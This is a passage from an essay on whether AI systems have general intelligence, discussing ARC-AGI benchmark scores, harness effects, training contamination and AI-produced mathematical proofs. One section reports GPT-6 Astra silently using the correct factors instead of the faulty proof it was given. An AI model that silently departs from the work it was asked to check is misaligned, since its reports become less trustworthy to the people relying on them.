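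This is too quick an inference from how a network was trained to how it works. Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained to predict the next token, but researchers had to trace its activity to discover that it adds numbers by two parallel paths. Vannacci also asks for cognitive behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. A machine that people fully understood could never pass this test, however capable it was. If scientists fully explained the human brain, the same reasoning would seem to imply that people had no intelligence either.

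The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more careful version of the objection in the comments on Daily Nous. Like Block, he uses a lookup table to argue that behaviour alone can't prove intelligence. People infer intelligence from a person's behaviour partly because they know that the person has a human brain and isn't secretly using a phone. Maudlin thinks that considering a machine's different origin is part of weighing all the evidence, not a bias against machines. This weakens step 3, because the same behaviour can reasonably support different conclusions about a person and a machine. However, the machine's origin doesn't show that its behaviour comes from anything like a lookup table.

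Other readers questioned the definition. Daniel Story noticed that the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismisses the demand for a body as biased towards humans. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations. The comment replies that the Oracle of Delphi would be intelligent if it answered every question correctly, even if it never started anything on its own. Conner found this too brief, since his point concerned general intelligence in particular. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly criticizes the comment for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two terms meant the same thing.

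### Strange intelligence

All these arguments assume that a system can have more or less general intelligence than a person. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject a single scale of general intelligence. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's account of "savant" systems, which are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general if it covers more kinds of goal and environment. But there are countless possible goals and environments, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any way of counting and weighting them would be arbitrary.

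For example, suppose a person scores 80 for conversation, 30 for chess and 90 for finding the way around an unfamiliar building, while a machine scores 85, 99 and 20. With equal weights, the machine has a slightly higher average, 68 to 67. If finding the way counts double, the person leads by 73 to 56. If the machine scored higher on all three tasks, it would come out ahead whatever the weights, but in most comparisons between people and current AI systems the result depends on them.

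Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" if it resembles ours and "strange" if it doesn't. They expect AI to remain strange, combining great ability with mistakes that few people would make. So a single bizarre failure doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. A high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a system has general intelligence either. Such tests may indicate wider abilities in people, but the same abilities may not go together in a machine.

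KataGo's losses to the ring attack fit this account well. But calling an error "strange" can be too easy an excuse. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument concerns only isolated failures, and a system that makes many kinds of mistakes across many ordinary tasks does have a narrower range.

Another paper from February 2026, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues), argues that even human intelligence is not general. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is one of its four authors. They argue that evolution adapted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people think their intelligence is general because they don't notice what they can't do. Even Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not hard to write programs that beat him easily.

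Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and to do useful things that people can't. They would measure it mainly by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, which is close to Chollet's approach. If they are right about people, the sceptic is correct that AI systems lack general intelligence, but humans lack it too. The sceptic could easily restate the conclusion, though, by saying that AI systems can't learn as wide a range of tasks as people can.

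Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system general has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, what counts as success, and how much time, data and computing power the system may use. Without a definite set of tasks, a claim of general intelligence cannot be tested. He also proves that a small change in how often tasks occur can make a system lose its generality, if tasks it fails become more common.

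### Grid puzzles

Chollet introduced such a set with his definition. ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each gives a few examples of an input grid and the matching output, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented puzzle in this style, with numbers standing for colours:

```
Example 1    0 3 3 3 0        0 3 3 3 0
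             0 3 0 3 0   →    0 3 4 3 0
             0 3 3 3 0        0 3 3 3 0

Example 2    3 3 3 0 0        3 3 3 0 0
             3 0 0 0 0   →    3 0 0 0 0
             3 3 3 0 0        3 3 3 0 0

Test         3 3 3 3 3 3
             3 0 0 3 0 0   →  ?
             3 3 3 3 3 3
```

The rule is to fill any area that a line of 3s encloses completely. Nothing changes in the second example because the shape has a gap. In the test, the two zeros on the left become 4s, but the two on the right stay the same because they reach the edge of the grid. Someone who saw only the first example might think the rule was to colour the middle cell.

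The puzzles avoid language and school knowledge. They rely on what some psychologists call core knowledge, the basic assumptions about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers, shapes, and space that people seem to have from birth or very early in life. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other puzzles should not help.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and describes their history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying out combinations of handwritten operations. Language models that answer without a chain of thought were still doing poorly in March 2026. Models that reason before answering did much better. The foundation's July 2026 report *Claude Opus 5* lists a score of 97.5% for that model on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with the same format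 but puzzles that need longer reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 in the first version.

### Interactive environments

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. At each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and presses one of a few keys or selects a cell, without being told what the keys do or how to win. In the public environment ls20, the player has three lives on the first level, and someone who pressed keys at random would pass that level about once in 355 tries.

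In a level of this style, the player might see a small blue square, a white tile and two orange shapes, one of them lying on its side. Pressing a key moves the blue square. When it crosses the white tile, one of the orange shapes makes a quarter turn. After a few crossings the two shapes match, and moving the blue square onto one of them ends the level. The player has to discover how to move, what the tile does and what the goal is. The next level might add a second tile that changes the shapes' colour.

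The score for a level compares the number of actions that the system took, a, with a human baseline, h:

S = (h / a)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A system that beats the baseline gets slightly more than 100%, up to a cap. Later levels count for more. In a five-level environment, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, each divided by 15.

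Suppose a system matches the baseline on levels 1 and 4, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and 25% more on level 3, and never finishes level 5:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.64 + 4 × 1 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 49%

The final score is the average over all environments. Counting actions follows Chollet's idea that an intelligent learner needs little experience, because each action gives the player one more observation of the environment. But the count measures only part of what his definition requires, because it leaves out everything a model does between actions. A model can write thousands of words before each move without lowering its score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on these benchmarks, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand once it took cost into account.

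Ten members of the public tried each environment, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level. So when the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the environments, it doesn't mean that every person can solve them all. The human baseline for a level is roughly the middle result among those who finished it, so a typical person, who would fail some levels, would probably score below 100%.

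### Scores from March to September 2026

The first two scores below are the highest for any model at the time. They come from the *ARC-AGI-3* paper and the foundation's *Claude Opus 5*, and the last two from its September report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
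| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

All these results are for environments that the foundation keeps private. In March, it stopped each model once it had used about five times as many actions as people needed. A model that finished every level within this limit would have scored at least about 4%, so Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%, must have failed most levels.

A score of 99.9% means that the system finished practically every level in about as few actions as the human baseline. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% is harder to interpret. It could have earned that score by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline in 62.7% of the environments and failing the rest completely.

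### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It sends the model each new frame, controls how much of the earlier game the model can still see, and may provide tools. The foundation compares models using results from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the context (the text and images available to the model at any one time).

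Context length matters a great deal in these games. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one token per cell, about 250 frames would fill a million-token context. The model would then lose access to what it had learned on earlier levels unless something stored or summarised it.

The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026) that the gap is not progress over time, since the same model took both tests on the same day. The model's knowledge of the environments can't explain the gap either, because it was the same in both tests. Most likely, the Standard harness kept GPT-6 Astra from using abilities it had. This resembles the Turing test results, where the same network passed with one prompt and failed with another.

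The gap doesn't tell us how much of the 99.9% is due to the model. The foundation has good reason to be careful, because people can build their own solutions into a harness. Researchers from Duke University built a harness while working on three public environments. When tested on other public environments, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of TR87, but left it at 0% on BP35. A harness with tricks for only a few games could not produce 99.9% across dozens of hidden environments, but one with good general strategies for such games might. Its designers would then deserve some of the credit.

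If OpenAI's features only help a model keep track of long tasks of any kind, it seems fair to count them as part of the system, as we count a person's memory. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will become part of AI companies' own systems. Even so, the 99.9% can't be compared with Claude Opus 5's 30.16%, because these results don't show what Opus 5 would score with an equally suitable harness.

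### Training on similar puzzles

Another possible explanation for the rise is that developers trained their models on similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with the grid puzzles, intentionally or not. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, most new ones will resemble at least one of them.

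The foundation's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3, which wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning while working on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. ARC-AGI uses these numbers for these colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. The model's training data must have included a good deal of ARC-AGI material. This doesn't show that the data included the hidden puzzles, or how much the material helped.

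ARC-AGI-3 makes such training less useful. Only 25 of its 135 environments are public, and these are easier than the hidden ones and share few rules with them, so memorising them would do little to raise a model's official score. The designers also checked that environments were not too alike. They considered two too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

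Developers could still create thousands of similar games and train a model to explore them efficiently. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it, but no one can tell from scores alone, including those published for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, whether it took place. Knowledge of similar games can't explain the difference between Astra's two results, because both came from the same model, although that model may have practised with OpenAI's context features during training.

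Even if a model had learned from similar games, a high score would show that it could work out small games in general, since it had to find new rules and goals each time, but not that it could learn other unfamiliar skills as efficiently. Researchers could test for that ability with tasks that require the same kind of exploration but look nothing like coloured grids, such as figuring out an unknown machine or an invented language.

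Chollet raised a more basic problem in his original paper, where he wrote that nobody should use a test of this kind on AI systems with more built-in knowledge than people are born with. Before they take the test, language models learn from vast amounts of text, which may include descriptions of thousands of games. An adult also brings years of experience, but the comparison of actions doesn't measure how much experience either side had before the first move.

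### Why ARC Prize does not call the result general intelligence

OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, but the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. The foundation's March paper helps explain why. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC-AGI-3 tests four parts of this ability (exploring, building a model of the environment, working out a goal, and planning), but only in short, turn-based games without language. Someone could excel at these games and still be unable to learn a trade, run a laboratory or deal with an unreliable colleague. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly argues that the ARC-AGI tests in general may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

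The foundation designed the series to find things that people learn easily and machines don't, so a high score shows only that one such gap has closed. In March the foundation still considered highly efficient adaptation by machines well out of reach and called ARC-AGI-3 the only general test of its kind that AI systems had not mastered. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra had learned hidden games in about as few actions as people, at least with OpenAI's harness.

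This result matters for the two-part claim even if it falls short of general intelligence. The model could not have copied human play in the hidden environments, and nobody had given it a method for winning them. A sceptic can reply that it had learned from people how to explore and plan in general, but people also learn much of this from others. To keep the claim testable, a sceptic who asks for a harder test would have to say in advance which unfamiliar tasks would be enough.

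## New results in mathematics as evidence

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could originate nothing and could only do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Open problems in mathematics are a good test of her objection. Unlike a game in a hidden environment, whose designers know the solution, an open problem has no known solution, so a model can't have copied one and nobody could have ordered a machine to carry one out. But people and computers can check a proposed proof step by step.

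### Criteria stated in advance

Some sceptics said beforehand what would change their minds. In 2023 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, argued that language models don't form new concepts, and put the chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years at 3 to 10%. A reader asked whether it would surprise him if a model solved a mathematical problem by introducing a new definition that people found compelling and useful. He replied that a new definition alone wouldn't impress him much, because a short script could print a long list of definitions and a few would probably be useful. He said he would be impressed if a model had been the first to think of one of the standard notions of curvature.

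Another reader suggested a more testable version, that within three years no field would widely adopt a useful new concept from a language model, for example through a widely cited paper. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed, but allowed for marginal cases in which a model helped find a concept. He later came to think that models might form some concepts in a limited way, though he would still be surprised if they produced many as useful as those of human mathematicians.

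Thane Ruthenis made another set of sceptical predictions in March 2025. He expected reinforcement learning to produce reliable tools for particular tasks, but not abilities that extended far beyond subjects where answers are easy to verify. He also expected that apparent innovations by AI would really come from people using automated program search cleverly. He left open what would follow if AI solved mathematics.

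These criteria require more than a new answer. It helps to separate four grades of novelty:

- **Finding a forgotten solution.** The system locates an answer that somebody has already published.
- **Searching a space that people defined.** People specify what counts as a candidate and how to score it, and the system finds a better candidate than anyone had.
- **Combining known techniques.** The system puts existing ideas together in a way that solves a problem nobody had solved.
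- **Introducing a concept that others adopt.** The system's idea helps people solve further problems.

### Forgotten solutions

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, posed more than a thousand problems, which mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems. GPT-5 had instead found existing papers that solved them. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

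Finding these solutions was useful, because a solution may be hidden in a paper that uses different terms or deals mainly with something else, but it added nothing to mathematics. The episode also showed that open problems are a flawed test, because mathematicians can be nearly certain that a proof is correct, but a search of the literature can always miss an earlier one. A model could even have read a forgotten proof in training and reproduced it without anyone recognising it.

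### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, combines a language model with an automatic search for better programs:

1. People supply a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that scores any candidate.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the best programs found so far and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs each changed program and scores it.
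5. Promising programs go into a database, and the loop starts again from step 2.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, a standard way of combining two square tables of numbers. The usual method for two-by-two tables takes eight multiplications of individual entries, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes seven. A four-by-four table can be treated as a two-by-two table of blocks, so using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

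The saving grows when the method is applied to blocks within blocks. Multiplying two tables with 1,024 rows and columns takes about 282 million (49⁵) multiplications with Strassen's method and about 255 million (48⁵) with the new one.

AlphaEvolve found the method with 48 multiplications indirectly, by improving a program that used gradient descent to look for such methods. The evaluator gave higher scores to programs that found methods with fewer multiplications. Nobody had found this method in 56 years, so the result goes beyond what people had achieved. But people defined the search space, the score and the search loop, so the result also fits Ruthenis's description of a clever use of program search.

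### The unit distance problem

The next result, found without a search loop built for the problem, concerns a question Erdős asked in 1946. Given n points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Square grids do well if their spacing is chosen carefully. If adjacent points are a fifth of a unit apart, a point far from the edge has 12 others at distance one, because 5² = 3² + 4². Larger grids with suitable spacing give each point more others at distance one, but the number per point grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

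In 2026 an internal OpenAI model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for a fixed ε above zero, which disproves the conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a shorter proof that they checked themselves. Roughly, it works like this:

1. Replace the square grid with a lattice, a regular grid in a space of many dimensions, built from a number system that extends the ordinary fractions.
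2. Find many lattice steps that have length one in every coordinate, where each coordinate is itself a point in a plane.
3. Keep only one coordinate of each lattice point, which turns the lattice into points in a plane. Any two lattice points separated by one of these steps become two points one unit apart.
4. Let the number of dimensions grow. The number of points grows exponentially, but so does the number of unit steps from each point, which keeps the number of pairs above n^(1+ε).

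According to Alon and colleagues, the proof depends on ideas that several groups of number theorists had already developed. Mathematicians had used similar infinite families of number systems to build codes and pack spheres. The new step was to let the number of dimensions grow without limit in this problem. Most experts probably believed the conjecture was true, but the model's chain of thought included the idea that enormously complicated number systems might provide counterexamples.

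The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the exposition. Will Sawin, one of the mathematicians who checked it, found that part of the argument was needlessly complicated. The simplified proof gives an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Sawin has since raised it to about 0.014. The best known upper bound is still n^(4/3).

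This result combines known techniques, but "faster human work" is a poor description of it, because people knew the tools without having a method for the problem, and many expected the opposite answer. The result also counts against Ruthenis's prediction that people, not models, would be responsible for any innovations.

Another AI system may have found much of the same argument. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a group of agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, they produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure. But the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false, which makes it easier to choose a direction.

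### A proof about primitive sets

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. For example, {6, 10, 15} is primitive but {6, 10, 30} is not. Erdős measured such sets by adding 1/(a log a) for every member a, using natural logarithms. In 1966, Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member is at least x, this sum can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. The best earlier upper limit was about 1.399.

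Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, prove the conjecture by a method that output from GPT-5.4 Pro suggested. They describe it in terms of random chains of numbers, but note that many of their arguments also work as flows through a network. In outline, the proof can be put this way:

1. Imagine water flowing through the whole numbers, always from a number to one of its multiples. The amount that passes through n is v(n) = 1/(n log n).

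2. Let Λ(q) be log p if q is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise. For every q that divides n, the number n receives a share Λ(q)/log n of its water from n/q. These shares add up to exactly 1. For example, 12 receives 28% of its water from 6, 28% from 3 and 44% from 4.

3. The water that leaves n for its multiples is the sum of v(nq)Λ(q)/log(nq) over all q. Known estimates for prime numbers show that this is never more than v(n), so no number sends out more than it receives. Any surplus drains away.

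4. Draw a line at x. All the water that reaches numbers from x upwards must cross the line from some smaller number m. The total is

Σ_{m<x} (1/m) Σ_{q≥x/m} Λ(q)/(q log²(mq))

The inner sum is about 1/log x for every m, and the numbers 1/m add up to about log x. The total is therefore about 1, with an error of at most a constant divided by log x.

5. A drop of water only ever moves from a number to one of its multiples, so it can pass through at most one member of a primitive set. The amounts v(a) for the members of the set therefore can't add up to more than the water that crossed the line, which is what the conjecture claims.

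A company called Math Inc. has written a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that each step follows from earlier ones.

The rule that the shares add up to 1 is a textbook identity. Earlier work on primitive sets had, in effect, also used chains, but those always divided a number by its largest prime factor. The new idea is to choose the factor at random, with these particular weights. Alexeev and colleagues write that mathematicians seem to have overlooked it since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. They used it to settle another 1966 conjecture and a revised version of one that specialists considered central to the area. They also used it to find a shorter proof of a conjecture that one of them, Jared Lichtman, had proved earlier.

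This is the best case so far for the highest grade of novelty. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, was among those who adopted the idea, and it helped with problems other than the one it first solved. It came within three years of the exchange with Benson-Tilsen, but it is less clear whether it meets his standard. People worked out the general theory and most likely chose many of the applications, and it's too early to tell how widely others will use the method. It is a useful concept in one branch of number theory, but a much narrower one than curvature.

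### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, or can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each problem.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, can blow up. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) states that for any viscosity, some smooth force can act on a fluid at rest so that it moves smoothly for a while, with finite energy, before its speed grows without limit. The Clay Institute's rules for its Navier–Stokes prize allow such a force. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most people who talk about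 the problem mean the version without a force, which the proof leaves open.

In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI reports that about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof by far the most important by an AI model up to then, if it survived further scrutiny.

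The Navier–Stokes result is a less clear test of originality than the unit distance result, because people were already close to a solution. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on related equations with help from Claude and Codex. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's complaint that he had put all his drafts into Codex and that OpenAI did not tell him whether it had trained its model on them. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work. It first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but later said an investigation had ruled out any influence.

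*Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (November 2026) adds that two of its authors had an unpublished proof that used the same mechanism as OpenAI's paper on these simpler equations. This doesn't show that the model copied their proof. The mechanism is named after two earlier researchers, Craik and Criminale, so both groups could have found it in the literature.

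### What a computer check covers

A Lean check makes it very unlikely that a theorem is false, provided the theorem is stated correctly in Lean. It doesn't show that an accompanying written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Astra returned a Lean proof that worked, because it had silently used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

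Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof and the Lean code. One written estimate requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and has a different proof. The researchers say the Lean code doesn't confirm the written proof, but they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

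By early December 2026 the checking of the most prominent results had reached this stage:

| Result | Computer check | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force (OpenAI) | Lean proof accepted | Experts still verifying in November; Clay's review not finished |
| First half of the Yang–Mills problem (OpenAI) | Lean proof of about a million lines | Five physicists accept it but don't claim to understand it fully |
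| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | Lean organisations certified the statement and proof | Nobody fully understands the proof |
| Navier–Stokes without a force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | No outside check by late November | A data file needed for one step was still missing |

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the Lean proof of the hypothesis has 17 million lines. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he directed the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics. If so, he can't have supplied the method for those steps.

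The Yang–Mills problem is to determine whether an important theory in particle physics has a rigorous mathematical foundation and whether it allows massless particles. OpenAI's proof covers only the foundation and builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. On his account, people had a plan but too few of them carried it out, which fits well with the claim that neural networks only speed up human work.

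A correct proof may also teach people very little. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician James Maynard said it had been very difficult to learn anything from OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript. By November, *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026) found that the manuscript offered specialists "fresh ideas". But nobody has yet used it to solve other problems the way Alexeev and colleagues used the random chains.

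In October 2026 OpenAI also published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. One manuscript claims that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points* (2026) already uses a theorem and part of the method from that manuscript on a related question. Claude helped to make the paper's key observation and to write it, so this is only partly a case of people adopting a machine's idea. We can't tell from the number of manuscripts how many contain new concepts.

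### Many attempts and chosen problems

Companies announce successes, so their results may give too favourable a picture. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 open problems in one attempt. It would solve about two problems with one attempt at each, and about 64 with 50 independent attempts at each. A report of only the 64 solutions would be accurate but misleading about what the model can do on a fixed budget.

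OpenAI tried all the open Millennium Prize Problems, including Navier–Stokes, and a few others at the same time. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, roughly 130 billion of them for the Navier–Stokes proof. These figures matter for estimating reliability and cost, but they don't make the proof a lucky guess, because a model that finds one proof and can verify it has solved the problem, however many attempts failed.

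A better reason for caution is that Erdős and the Clay Mathematics Institute had already identified the problems as precise and worth answering. OpenAI's account also shows how much people steered the work. Researchers started the project after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. They moved agents to Navier–Stokes after other agents had solved a version of the Euler problem, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The proofs are therefore little evidence of an ability to decide what is worth studying. This doesn't make them unoriginal, since human mathematicians often work on other people's questions too.

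### Research without a clear check

Mathematics also gives unusually clear feedback because a computer can check a proof. This helps in training, which can use reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and in long searches, where agents can discard mistakes before building on them. AlphaFold's developers had a similar advantage because they could compare its predictions with measured structures. In most research, no program can check whether an experiment was well chosen or whether its results support the conclusion.

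We therefore can't infer from the new proofs that models would do equally well at such research. A computer can verify a proof, so the proofs also don't contradict Ruthenis's prediction that abilities trained on easily verified answers would not extend far beyond tasks with such answers. His prediction that models would not innovate by themselves has been much less accurate, at least in mathematics.
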